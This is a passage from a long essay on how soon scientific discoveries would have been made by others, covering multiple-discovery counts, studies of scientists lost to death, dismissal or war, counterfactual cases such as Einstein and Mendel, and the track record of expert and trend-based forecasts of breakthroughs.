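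The lowest figure comes from patents. Until 2013 the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if somebody else had applied earlier. When two applicants claimed the same invention, the patent office held a proceeding called an interference. Ina Ganguli, Jeffrey Lin and Nicholas Reynolds collected 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compares these with 6.3 million successful applications from about the same period. Even if every decision involved a true multiple, the rate of multiples would be only 0.02 per cent.

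That is less than a hundredth of the rate in structural biology. Some of the difference may be real, since inventors can check existing patents and avoid them. But an interference happened only if two applications claimed substantially the same invention and an examiner noticed. Clancy also tried a broader measure, the share of patents that examiners cited as grounds for rejecting a later application, which was about 14 per cent in a large sample. After allowing for later applicants who could narrow their claims and still get a patent, he estimates that inventors reinvent at most about 8 per cent of patented inventions in a decade, or 0.8 per cent a year. He puts little weight on this estimate, because some later applicants may have copied the invention, and other people who would have reinvented it may have found the patent and stopped.

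The counts that come closest to covering all the work in a scientific field all give roughly 2 to 3 per cent as the share of discoveries made independently more than once. That corresponds to the first row of the Poisson table, where 94 per cent of the possible discoveries go unmade during the period, so most of what could be found in such a field at a given time may have to wait.

### From duplication to delay

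Clancy used these counts to estimate how long a replacement would take. If a researcher has a 2 to 3 per cent chance of losing the race during a year-long project, the chance that somebody else will publish the result should still be 2 to 3 per cent a year after the researcher drops the project. A typical paper would therefore have a 54 to 67 per cent chance (0.97²⁰ to 0.98²⁰) of not being replaced within 20 years. The average replacement delay in the model would be about 33 to 50 years.

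If the project takes two years, the same risk is spread over twice the time, and the chance of no replacement in 20 years rises to between 74 and 82 per cent. If the risk is only 0.1 per cent a year, the chance is 98 per cent.

These figures depend on the yearly chance staying the same for two decades, but Clancy notes that it could rise or fall. New knowledge might make the missing result easier to see, or the field might move on. The figures also leave out how other researchers would respond to the gap. Many avoid topics they know somebody else is working on. If that person left, some of them might take up the topic, so an estimate based on finished duplicates would overstate the wait for a replacement. Researchers can measure this effect only when a field loses somebody, or when war or politics cuts off one group of scientists from another.

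An average yearly chance of replacement also hides large differences between ideas, which affect the estimate. If every idea has a yearly chance of 2.5 per cent, 60 per cent of ideas will have no replacement after 20 years. Suppose instead that many people are working on one idea in ten, and hardly anyone is working on the rest. If the first group has a yearly chance of 16 per cent and the second has 1 per cent, the average is still 2.5 per cent, but 74 per cent of ideas will have no replacement after 20 years. Nearly all of these are in the second group. Only 3 per cent of ideas in the first group will still lack a replacement.

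### Which discoveries have a backup

The busy group probably contains many of the discoveries that people would call breakthroughs. Clancy points out that if the chance of a replacement is 10 per cent a year, the chance of none in 20 years falls to 12 per cent. He chose the 10 per cent as an illustration and did not measure it, so the 12 per cent is also only illustrative. But there is good evidence that important problems attract more searchers.

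The clearest evidence again comes from proteins. In a second study, Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein structure would bring, using only what scientists could have known before starting work, such as whether the protein occurs in humans and how many papers had already discussed it. The proteins with the highest predicted citations attracted the most teams, and the most popular group of related proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. In their first study, papers on proteins that more than one team had solved received 26 citations over the next five years, compared with 17 for the others. Hagstrom also found that more frequently cited scientists were more likely to have lost a race at some point, even after he allowed for how much they had published.

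In the model, the replacement delay depends on the combined rate at which everyone except the discoverer would find the result. When people can see beforehand that a result will matter, more of them look for it, which raises that rate and shortens the delay. Clancy concludes that the main trunk of knowledge is robust but the positions of the branches and twigs are not.

However, many searchers can still have a low combined rate of discovery. Mathematicians knew for more than three centuries that a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would be famous, and very many people tried to find one, but most of them had a discovery rate of practically zero. If Wiles had given up in 1990, the delay would have depended on the few specialists who understood the methods he was using. This is the gap in the evidence that Merton described, since a list of discoverers does not show how many people failed or how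 close they came.

Clancy thinks the most fragile discoveries are those whose importance only becomes clear afterwards. Few people look for them, so if one researcher gives up, it may be a long time before another makes the discovery, even though a great deal may later depend on it. Mendel's rules of heredity, which nobody rediscovered for 35 years, fit this description.

Simonton lists X-rays, radioactivity, penicillin and Teflon among discoveries made by accident. Nobody was looking for them, but an accidental discovery can still have a high rate if many people are in a position to make it. When Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, physicists in many countries were working with the same kind of vacuum tube, and some had already noticed fogged photographic plates nearby without finding out why. Alexander Fleming's discovery of penicillin in 1928 needed a particular mould to land on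 a dish of bacteria and somebody to take an interest in it, so a replacement might have taken longer.

A lunchtime experiment by the psychologist and economist Herbert Simon suggests that many people could have found Max Planck's formula for the radiation from a hot body once they had the measurements and knew what to ask. As Simonton describes it, Simon told eight colleagues, all good applied mathematicians, that he had data that followed one simple curve for large values and another for small ones, and asked for a formula that would fit the whole range. Within minutes, five of them had unknowingly arrived at Planck's formula, which was part of the work that won him a Nobel Prize. Some of them may have half remembered it from their studies, and Planck also had to explain why the formula was true, which was much harder.

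Forecasters mostly ask about discoveries that can be specified in advance. Other people can look for these too, so the date is less likely to depend on one person. But a specified target can have a prerequisite that nobody recognises as one. In the 1980s Gerhard Frey suggested, and Ken Ribet proved, that Fermat's Last Theorem would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves that dated from the 1950s. Wiles began the work that led to his proof only after Ribet's result. A forecaster in 1980 who counted the mathematicians working on Fermat's problem would have left out most of the people the date depended on.

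## What happened when leading scientists were lost or cut off

Clancy's estimate that a typical paper would take decades to replace does not account for how other researchers respond when one of them leaves. Economists have tried to measure that response by studying cases where death, dismissal or war removed scientists for reasons that had little to do with how their research was going.

### Eminent scientists who died early

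In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Azoulay, Wang and Graff Zivin followed the coauthors of 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still doing research. They chose these scientists from roughly the top 5 per cent of their profession, judged by grants, citations, patents, prizes and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. On average the stars died at 57 and had 47 coauthors. For each coauthor, the economists found a similar scientist whose own star collaborator was still alive and whose output had followed the same path until the death. If the two scientists' output then diverged, the death was the likely cause.

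The coauthors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover. According to an MIT press release, *When 'superstar' scientists die* (2008), the drop came only several years after the death. The loss was larger for coauthors who worked on topics close to the star's and for coauthors of the most heavily cited stars. But it was no larger when the star had been well connected at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. *Superstar Extinction* therefore attributes the decline to the loss of an "irreplaceable source of ideas" rather than a patron. "Irreplaceable" goes too far, because the study followed only people who had worked with the star, and somebody else might have taken up the same problems.

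In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) looked for such people by following whole subfields. They studied 452 star scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 at a median age of 61, about four in ten of them suddenly. They defined a subfield as the papers that the medical database PubMed lists as closest in content to one of the star's recent papers. PubMed lists 72 such papers for a 1998 paper from Ira Herskowitz's laboratory on how yeast forms spores. They compared 3,076 subfields that had lost a star with 31,142 in which a similar star was still alive, and did not count the stars' own papers.

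After a star died, the star's former coauthors published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the subfield, relative to the comparison group, and everybody else published 8.6 per cent more. Coauthors had written only about a ninth of the papers, so the two changes together come to a rise of about 5 per cent. The margin of error on that total includes no change at all. The papers by people who had never worked with the star were also unusually influential:

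| Citation rank among all papers of the same year | Change in papers by non-collaborators |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1 per cent | +38% |

Chance could explain the first three figures but is unlikely to explain the last three. Even so, the true figure for the top 1 per cent could be anywhere from about 17 to 61 per cent.

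Most of the growth came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield while the star was alive. They worked on its central topics but drew on newer research and on papers from outside the subfield. Few of the stars could have used control over grants or journals to keep them out. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on an NIH panel that judged grant applications, and three edited journals. But the rise was about 13 per cent where the star had been in the more cited half, and 4 per cent elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. A star's former coauthors may also have kept outsiders away after the death, since fewer entered when those coauthors sat on grant panels, but these comparisons are less certain.

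This is good evidence that some scientists avoid a problem because they know who is working on it, so Clancy's figures probably do overstate how long a replacement would take, at least in the life sciences. But it's unclear whether the newcomers made up for the star's lost work. Suppose that non-collaborators had written all of a subfield's most cited papers except the star's. A 38 per cent rise in their output would then replace the star's papers only if the star had written no more than about 27 per cent of the total.

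The newcomers' total output did not rise, so their papers in the star's subfield replaced papers they would have written elsewhere. A star's death could therefore bring one discovery forward and delay another. The largest gains came in subfields that had been losing momentum in the star's last years, so they are a poor guide to what would have happened if Newton had died in 1665.

### Scientists dismissed in Nazi Germany

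In 1933 the Nazi government passed a law that removed Jewish and politically suspect people from public posts, including those at universities. The economist Fabian Waldinger used the dismissals to study what scientists lose when their colleagues leave. Onozuka (2012), in a Japanese review of the study, reports that universities dismissed between 13 and 18 per cent of their researchers in 1933 and 1934, among them several Nobel laureates. Some departments lost more than half their staff while others at the same university lost nobody, so Waldinger could compare the remaining scientists across departments.

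His *Peer Effects in Science* (2012) covers all the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938. He found no sign that scientists became less productive after losing colleagues in their department, even outstanding ones. But in the 2009 version, he estimated that losing a coauthor of average quality cut a scientist's output by about 13 per cent in physics and 16.5 per cent in chemistry. These losses are larger than the 5 to 8 per cent that followed the death of an American star, perhaps because a German scientist of the 1930s had fewer other coauthors to work with.

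Doctoral students depended on their own department much more than professors did, according to an earlier summary of *Peer Effects in Science*. This could affect when breakthroughs arrive, because a department that loses its best teachers may publish as much as before for some years and then lack the people who would have made the next generation's discoveries.

In *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, Waldinger (2012) compared the dismissals with the Allied bombing of university buildings during the Second World War. Losing a tenth of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much output typically varied) in the short run. Losing a tenth of its facilities lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and this effect wore off, while the effect of the dismissals lasted. His two results are compatible, because professors who stayed could be as productive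 as ever while their department produced less. The department had lost the work of the people it dismissed and did not find equally good successors.

However, most of the dismissed scientists soon emigrated, and many continued their research abroad. Onozuka notes that they almost stopped working with the colleagues who stayed, but news could still pass between them. Lise Meitner fled Berlin in July 1938 and was in Sweden when Hahn wrote to her about his puzzling results with uranium. Within a few weeks, she and her nephew Otto Frisch had explained them as fission. So the German figures show what happens to an institution when scientists leave it, but they are much weaker evidence about when discoveries would have been made if the same people had never lived.

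### Communities that stopped talking to each other

The First World War stopped news from crossing between the two sides in much of science, so each side had to do without the other's discoveries unless it could make them itself. Scientists in the Allied countries lost contact with those in Germany and Austria-Hungary in 1914, and an Allied boycott kept them apart until the mid-1920s. Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger studied this period by comparing scientists who had relied on leading research from countries now on the other side with scientists who had relied on leading research from home.

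After 1914 the first group published fewer papers in top journals than the second, produced less work that later earned Nobel nominations, and introduced fewer new scientific terms. The fall was about twice as large for scientists who had depended on the top 1 per cent of papers as for those who had depended on the top 3 per cent. Conscription and shortages hurt both groups, so comparing them removes some, but not necessarily all, of the war's other effects.

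Scientists produced less after losing access to foreign journals, which suggests that for several years no one nearby supplied the ideas in the missing papers. This supports Mill against Kroeber, who expected replacements almost at once, but the study measures how much scientists produced, not how long any particular result was delayed.

The Cold War separated Soviet from Western mathematicians for much longer, though less completely, since American publishers translated some of the main Soviet journals. The two communities came to specialise in different branches of mathematics. After the Soviet Union collapsed, many Soviet mathematicians moved to the United States, and George Borjas and Kirk Doran studied the effect on American mathematicians. Those whose work overlapped with Soviet specialities then published less than other Americans, were less likely to write a very successful paper,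 and more often moved to weaker universities or stopped publishing. The newcomers' papers made up for the lost output, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that they greatly increased the total.

The number of university posts in American mathematics did not rise to match the number of newcomers, so many of them took places that others would have held. Like the outsiders who moved into a subfield after its star scientist died, they changed who did the work more than how much of it appeared. Mill's reasoning about large numbers would instead predict faster progress with more able people.

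Soviet and American mathematicians specialised differently, and each group was ahead in some branches and behind in others. This suggests that prerequisites left the order of progress partly open and the two groups made different choices. Under a completely fixed order, both would have reached the same results in the same sequence, though perhaps at different speeds. A forecaster in Moscow in 1970 therefore could not safely have assumed that American mathematicians would solve problems in the Soviet order. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger found a similar divergence after 1914, when the titles of papers from the two sides in the First World War became less alike.

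Scientists who were cut off from each other sometimes made the same discovery anyway. In 1971 Stephen Cook, in Toronto, showed that a fast method for one particular kind of problem would make a very wide class of search problems easy. Leonid Levin published essentially the same result in the Soviet Union in 1973, without knowing of Cook's. But both men built on the theory of computation that Turing and others developed in the 1930s, and this shared background makes the case only a limited test of whether the discovery was bound to come.

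### Why papers and citations cannot date a breakthrough

None of these studies measures how long a single great discovery would have been delayed. Azoulay and colleagues ranked papers against about 17 million others, so their most highly cited 1 per cent contains roughly 173,000 papers, too many to be a list of breakthroughs. Even if one of those papers was a breakthrough that the star would have made sooner, it would still count as a gain.

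Most of the stars had also done their main work by the time they died, on average more than thirty years after taking their degree. A scientist's death at 61 shows what others do without her next ten or fifteen years of work, but not what they would have done without the discoveries that made her a star. Testing that would require studying future stars who died at, say, 25, and nobody can identify them. Most of the rise in outsiders' papers came in the subfields of stars who died younger, but few of the 452 stars were at the start of their careers.

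The results also may not apply to physics or mathematics. Life scientists mostly work in small, fairly independent subfields with many possible entrants. Azoulay and colleagues warn that succession may work differently in pure mathematics, where people often work alone, and in particle physics, where a few huge teams share very expensive machines.

Citations have also been the main evidence in an older dispute about whether science depends on a few people or on many. The *Ortega hypothesis* holds that progress comes mainly from many modest, specialised contributions, and the *Newton hypothesis* that it comes mainly from a few great scientists. (The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote that mediocre people do much of the work of science, but only because geniuses had given them a framework.) In 1972 the sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole found that important papers mostly cite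 papers by a small number of outstanding scientists, which favours the Newton hypothesis.

Citations show whose work influenced later science, but not that nobody else could have done it. If two chemists are close to the same result and one publishes a week earlier, she may collect nearly all the citations, even though without her the field would have had the result only a week later. Citations can also understate a person's importance. Experimenters seldom cite the people who perfected their instruments, though losing one of them might hold up a laboratory for years.

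### Looking for the rival

For a single discovery, the alternative is to imagine that its discoverer never lived, name the person most likely to have made it instead, and ask how close that person was. The science writer Philip Ball did this for several great discoveries in Nautilus' *If Not Darwin, Who?*. He noticed that the best replacement for a genius usually seemed to be another genius, as Mill had said of Newton. Ball acknowledges that this might only be because people overlook lesser-known candidates who could have made a discovery but did not. He also thinks it entirely possible that greatness always emerges, in one direction or another.

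The evidence is best when a rival left notebooks. Rosalind Franklin's notebooks show that she had realised DNA was a double helix with two complementary strands only weeks before she saw Watson and Crick's model in March 1953. The biochemist Aaron Klug, who studied the notebooks, discussed them with Crick, and both agreed that she would have solved the structure. Klug thought her results would have come out "gradually, not as a thunderbolt". Mill likewise expected that lesser successors would have done Newton's work gradually.

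Most cases are much more speculative. Macaulay expected only a short delay without Copernicus, but Ball thinks nobody else would have put the sun at the centre until the early seventeenth century, some sixty years after Copernicus published in 1543. Ball's candidate is Johannes Kepler, who had excellent observations and a half-mystical sense that such a universe would be harmonious. But Kepler learned the Copernican system from a teacher at university, so we can't tell whether he would have thought of it himself.

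### Einstein's two theories

Albert Einstein's special theory of relativity, published in 1905, describes how measurements of space and time differ between observers who move at steady speeds relative to each other. Hendrik Lorentz had already published the main equations in 1904. Henri Poincaré presented a corrected version in Paris on 5 June 1905, more than three weeks before the journal received Einstein's paper. Lorentz and Poincaré still believed in the ether, a substance thought to carry light, which Einstein's theory did not require.

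Without Einstein, physicists would have had the equations of special relativity just as early. If the discovery also includes giving up the ether, someone else would have had to do that. Lorentz and Poincaré were both reluctant to, but many younger physicists knew their work. A delay of a few years seems a reasonable guess, and several decades would be surprising.

Ball names James Clerk Maxwell as the person who would have discovered special relativity in Einstein's place. Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism had created the problem that the theory solved. He died in 1879 at 48, and Ball suspects he would have solved it with two more decades. We can't infer from this what would have happened if only Einstein had been missing, because Maxwell would still have been dead in 1905. It does suggest that Maxwell's early death may have delayed special relativity, perhaps by six years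 if he had needed the full two decades.

General relativity, which Einstein completed in November 1915, explains gravity as the curvature of space and time. Ball thinks Hermann Minkowski, who had taught Einstein in Zurich, might have completed the theory if he had lived, perhaps with the mathematician David Hilbert. In 1907 and 1908 Minkowski joined space and time into a four-dimensional spacetime, saw that an accelerating body follows a curved path through it, and began to think about gravity in these terms. He died suddenly in January 1909, aged 44, and Ball admits that we will never know how far he would have got.

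Minkowski's work is weaker evidence than Lorentz's equations, because he had not proposed that matter bends spacetime and was building on special relativity, which Einstein had already published. The near tie between Hilbert and Einstein also shows little about what either would have done without the other. Hilbert submitted his own paper on the equations of gravity five days before Einstein presented the final form of his, but he had taken up the problem after Einstein lectured on it in Göttingen that summer, and the two had been exchanging ideas.

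The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström, working more independently, published a different relativistic theory of gravity in 1912 and 1913. His theory implied that gravity does not bend light, and it could not explain a known small anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Without Einstein, astronomers might still have rejected it after the 1919 eclipse, if anyone had thought to look for bent starlight. Another route to general relativity began in 1939, when Markus Fierz and Wolfgang Pauli worked out how a particle that could carry gravity would behave. From the 1950s on, physicists showed that this approach leads to Einstein's equations. They already knew those equations, so the route might have taken longer without him. On that evidence, general relativity could have come forty or more years late, though a quicker mathematician might have cut the delay to ten or fifteen.

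Einstein was equally gifted when he worked on special and general relativity, but losing him would probably have delayed one much longer than the other. In 1905 at least two other people had most of special relativity, while in 1912 few physicists thought gravity needed a new theory. How long a field would wait for someone else to make a discovery depends on what other researchers are doing, so it can't be judged from the discoverer's brilliance alone.

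### Natural selection without Darwin or Wallace

Without Darwin, Wallace would have published natural selection in 1858. Ball also considered what would have happened without either man. He could find nobody among Darwin's supporters who would have worked out the theory alone, and asked James Lennox, a historian and philosopher of science who specialises in Darwin. Lennox replied that a very different theory of evolution might have won instead. He pointed to how hard Darwin struggled in his notebooks and early drafts, and to the many rival theories that were at least as popular as Darwin's in the late nineteenth century, such as Hugo de Vries's theory that new species appear in sudden jumps.

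Other people had the basic idea before Darwin and Wallace. In 1813 the physician William Charles Wells suggested that something like natural selection had produced differences in human skin colour. Patrick Matthew, a Scottish fruit grower, described the process more generally in 1831, in the appendix to a book on growing timber for warships. Darwin later acknowledged both. If they count, two people other than Darwin and Wallace had the idea in 45 years, which suggests an average wait of about twenty years for someone else to think of it. This estimate is very rough. Historians looked for forerunners only because Darwin had become famous, and Wells did not apply his idea to the origin of species.

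Matthew's appendix changed almost nothing, so a world without Darwin and Wallace would have lacked someone to assemble the evidence and persuade others. Lennox may well be right that no one was about to do this. Even with Darwin, though, most biologists did not accept natural selection as the main cause of adaptation until the 1930s and 1940s, after Ronald Fisher, J. B. S. Haldane and Sewall Wright had combined it with genetics. Anyone who calculated how inherited traits spread through a population would have had to allow for some carriers leaving more offspring than others. So the theory's first appearance as a serious proposal might have been delayed by half a century or more, but general agreement by much less. Lennox thinks biologists might even have reached their present views without a book like *On the Origin of Species*.

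### Mendel, whom biology did without

Mendel's case is the closest thing to a real experiment, because biologists ignored his 1866 paper and so worked for 34 years almost as if he had never lived. Nobody is known to have found his rules independently in that time. Darwin crossed two forms of snapdragon and reported in 1868 that the second generation contained 88 ordinary plants and 37 abnormal ones. This is not far from the three-to-one ratio that Mendel's rules predict, but Darwin was not looking for such a rule and did not notice how close he had come.

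The estimate of a 34-year replacement delay assumes that the rediscoverers of 1900 worked independently of Mendel. Correns wrote that he had the explanation before he read Mendel's paper, but the historian Hans-Jörg Rheinberger later found notes that Correns had taken on it in 1896. Historians also suspect that de Vries recognised the ratio only after reading Mendel, and doubt that Tschermak fully understood it. If all three needed the paper, nobody would have had the rules in 1900 without Mendel, and the delay would have been longer than 34 years, though probably not much longer. In 1899 the English biologist William Bateson was already urging breeders to count the different kinds of offspring from their crosses, and by then biologists also knew far more about chromosomes than they had in 1866.

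The figure could also be meaningless if Mendel and his rediscoverers did not make the same discovery. In 1979 the historian Robert Olby argued that Mendel was mainly interested in whether hybrids could give rise to new species, and that readers after 1900 found in his paper a theory of heredity that he had not quite proposed. If Olby is right, 1866 is the wrong date to count from. But Mendel's ratios and his explanation of them are in the paper, so the long wait was real if the discovery is defined more narrowly as those two things.

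On his blog, Ball describes two more cases, in which rivals made a discovery without knowing it or proposed an idea without convincing anyone, though he stresses that his suggestions are not definitive. Wolfgang Krätschmer and Donald Huffman made the football-shaped carbon molecule C60 in 1982 and 1983, but took it for junk until they read Harry Kroto and his colleagues' 1985 paper. At least three people besides Alfred Wegener, the first being Roberto Mantovani in 1889, proposed that the continents had once been joined. Without Wegener, the idea of continental drift would have appeared at almost the same time. Geologists might also have accepted it at the same time, since they were waiting for evidence from the ocean floor that nobody could collect until decades after his death.

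## How well the dates of breakthroughs have been forecast

Nobody in 1905 could have forecast the date of general relativity, but many advances depend less on one person's idea, and experts have been publishing forecast dates for them for decades. The record of these forecasts is a better test of Mill's claim about pace than any list of geniuses, but it is hard to score because most forecasters gave a single year or said only that something would happen by a certain time.

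### Why some dates should be easier than others

Dividing an advance into steps narrows the range of likely dates, as it did for Newton's successors in Mill's account. Suppose that an advance takes *k* steps, one after another, and that each has a constant discovery rate and the same average wait. If the whole advance takes *T* years on average, each step takes *T*/*k*. The standard deviation of a wait (its typical distance from the average) equals the average itself when the rate is constant, so for each step it is also *T*/*k*. If the steps are independent, the squares of these deviations add up to *k* × (*T*/*k*)², or *T*²/*k*. The standard deviation of the total is the square root of that:

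standard deviation = *T*/√*k*

For an advance that takes 20 years on average, this gives:

| Number of steps | Average wait per step | Standard deviation of the total | 80 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 years | 20 years | 2 to 46 years |
| 4 | 5 years | 10 years | 9 to 33 years |
| 100 | 10 weeks | 2 years | 17.5 to 22.6 years |

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who studied predictions about artificial intelligence, called work like that in the table's first row "insight" and work like that in the last row "grind". The Human Genome Project was mostly grind. It began in 1990, was planned to take fifteen years, and finished in 2003.

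A forecast based on a long list of steps can still be less certain than it looks. If one step takes ten years on average and a hundred short ones together take another ten, the standard deviation is about 10 years, the same as if the twenty years were split into four equal steps. A forecaster may also leave out a step that nobody has recognised yet, such as the link between Fermat's Last Theorem and elliptic curves. That makes the forecast too early, however narrow its range.

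Uncertainty that all the steps share does not average out. Suppose funding is equally likely to be generous, so that every step takes 30 per cent less time than expected, or tight, so that every step takes 30 per cent more. With a hundred steps, the advance will then take close to 14 or 26 years, and the standard deviation rises from 2 years to more than 6. Adding more steps hardly reduces the standard deviation. Mill's condition about steady general causes applies here too.

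### What one wrong guess can show

In 1901 Wilbur Wright said that men would not fly for fifty years, which is probably the best-known wrong forecast of a date in the history of technology. If he meant that there was an even chance of flight by 1951, with a constant rate until then, he was giving about a 3 per cent chance of flight by December 1903, when he and his brother flew. The forecast was badly wrong, but like Rutherford's it is a selected example.

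The remark still shows how an expert can go wrong. Wright knew how badly his 1901 glider had performed, but not how few steps remained. That autumn the brothers built a wind tunnel and found that the published lift figures they had relied on were misleading, and their 1902 glider flew well. Being confident that a solution is at least fifty years away requires knowing a good deal about the remaining steps. Someone who does not know them has reason to widen the range of possible dates in both directions, though it is easy to conclude instead that the solution must be far away.

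People tend to make their ranges too narrow. The psychologist Richard Larrick reported in 2004 that when people give a range they are 80 per cent sure of, the truth typically falls inside it only 30 to 40 per cent of the time. Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman raised this to nearly 60 per cent by asking for the low and high ends separately, so that people had to think of reasons for each.

### Panels of experts

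One remedy is to ask many experts. In the *Delphi method*, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer a questionnaire without meeting, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then answer again. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer used it in their *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964) to ask panels of experts when they expected various advances. The panels' median estimates put a permanent base on the Moon in the early 1980s and controlled fusion power in the mid-1980s. Neither exists yet. The fusion estimate was wrong because physicists had underestimated how hard it is to confine a hot plasma. There is no Moon base mainly because the United States cut its spending on space after the mid-1960s, which delayed every step at once.

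Japan has the longest series of such surveys. Its National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) and its predecessors have run one about every five years since the early 1970s. For the twelfth survey (2024), according to its invitation to respondents, NISTEP asked experts how important each of about 836 topics is and when it will come about, with a horizon of 2055. For the ninth survey, NISTEP reports, twelve panels reviewed the topics from the first five surveys and sorted them into fully realised, partially realised and not realised.

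They judged that about 70 per cent of the topics had come true at least in part, according to the Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011). The institute also gives the position about twenty years after each survey:

| Survey | Fully realised | Partially realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second | 21% | 63% | 16% |
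| Third | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The headline figure therefore depends heavily on partial successes. Without them, no survey's success rate after twenty years was above 28 per cent. That count is too harsh, though, because the surveys covered up to thirty years and the experts expected some topics to take longer than twenty.

These figures measure whether the forecast developments arrived more than whether they arrived on time. A topic that the experts dated to 1980 counts as a success in 1989 whether it arrived in 1975 or 1988. Testing the dates would require comparing each topic's forecast year with the year it arrived, and deciding how to treat topics that have not arrived yet. The surveys are good evidence that Japanese experts could name developments that were on the way, but much weaker evidence that they knew when those developments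 would arrive.

The fall in the share of fully realised topics from 28 to 10 per cent does not necessarily mean that the experts got worse at forecasting. NISTEP notes that the later surveys had more topics and gradually took in more fundamental science, where a result is more likely to depend on a few hard steps. The panels' standards may also have changed. A later check of the 1990s surveys used a more reliable method than a panel's opinion. According to the Institute for Future Engineering's annual report for 2022, researchers looked for published evidence that topics had come true and questioned experts about those they could not settle objectively.

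Repeating the questions makes experts agree more, especially about dates. Yokoo and Koshiba report in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* that in the second round of the tenth survey, the forecast dates for about a fifth of the topics moved two or three years later, and the range of answers narrowed for around half. This agreement may not make the forecast more accurate. Suppose each expert's date has an individual error of about 10 years and all the experts share a further error of about 8 years, perhaps because they expect the same budget. Averaging a hundred experts cuts the individual part to 1 year, but the total error is still about 8. If the experts then move towards each other, their answers may span only 5 years while the average is still about 8 years off.

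In *The Year 2000* (1967), the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. The list included two-way pocket phones, but also artificial moons to light large areas at night. Richard Albright had a panel grade the list for *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us about the Future?* (2002). The panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts correct, which is poor for events considered very likely, though about 80 per cent of those in computing and communications were correct. Some of the innovations that hadn't arrived may only be late, so the score doesn't separate errors about dates from errors about what is possible.

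### The cost of a technology

Kahn and Wiener probably did better on computing because it had a steady trend to follow. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how reliable such trends are. For 53 technologies, they chose past dates and forecast later costs from the cost data available up to then, without using any information about why costs had changed.

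In their basic model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock. Shocks are permanent, so if a shortage raises this year's cost, next year's decline starts from the higher level. The forecaster also has to estimate the fixed amount from a few years of data, and any mistake in it grows with every year ahead. If the typical shock is *K* and there are *m* past yearly changes to learn from, the typical error in the logarithm of the cost *τ* years ahead is:

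*K* × √(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

With shocks of about 10 per cent and sixteen past changes, the typical error is about 25 per cent after four years and a factor of nearly 1.8 after sixteen years. Farmer and Lafond found that real shocks tend to persist from one year to the next, which makes the errors larger. Once they allowed for that, the errors for different technologies and horizons fitted roughly the same distribution, so they could estimate fairly well how far off a cost forecast was likely to be.

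A cost trend is most useful for predicting when the cost will reach some target if the trend is fast as well as steady, because the same error in cost produces a larger error in the date when the cost falls slowly. In the example, the error after sixteen years typically puts the date out by about five years if the cost falls by 10 per cent a year, and by about nineteen years if it falls by 3 per cent.

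The price of solar panels has fallen quickly, from $256 per watt of capacity in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) to $0.82 in 2013. From experience with the other technologies, Farmer and Lafond estimated a roughly 5 per cent chance that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013. Prices have since more than halved, but one correct forecast at those odds is a weak test of their method. They contrast the method with expert forecasts, which for several decades underestimated the cost of American nuclear power by about a factor of three.

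This is the best record of any kind of forecast considered here, but its coverage is limited. The 53 technologies are ones whose costs somebody recorded for years, which probably leaves out many that failed early. The forecasts also predict only the future cost of technologies that already exist. Nobody in 1930 could have used a trend in solar cell prices to predict when a practical solar cell would be invented. Such a trend results from thousands of small improvements by many firms, so it is close to the bottom row of the table of steps, and it fits the rough generalisations that Mill allowed for progressive societies.

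### Waiting for a proof

Mathematical conjectures are nearer the top row and are unusually well-defined targets for forecasting. In *On the Distribution of Time-to-Proof of Mathematical Conjectures* (2013), Ryohei Hisano and Didier Sornette examined how long conjectures had taken to be proved, to see whether those times could be used to forecast when others would be.

They could not reject the simplest model, in which each open conjecture has a constant 1 per cent chance of being proved each year. The average wait would then be 100 years, with an 80 per cent range of 11 to 230 years. A mathematician using this model in 1980 would have given Fermat's Last Theorem an 18 per cent chance of being proved by 2000. The 343 years it had already gone unproved would not have changed that estimate, because the model assumes a constant rate.

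Hisano and Sornette did not recommend relying on that figure. The number of mathematicians has grown so much that the rate has probably changed, and this growth obscures the true distribution of waiting times. Their list of conjectures was also incomplete. Conjectures proved within a month seldom become famous enough to be listed, which makes waits look too long, while the omission of conjectures that are still open has the opposite effect. Past waiting times are therefore little help in forecasting the date of a breakthrough, even when everybody knows exactly what the breakthrough would be.

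### A test on thousands of published results

Famous conjectures are few, but *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test, called CUSP, built from 4,760 results that appeared between January 2024 and March 2026. Most came from *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and the rest were prominent papers and test scores in artificial intelligence. The researchers asked six language models questions about these results and scored each model mainly on results that appeared after its *cutoff*, the date when its training data ended.

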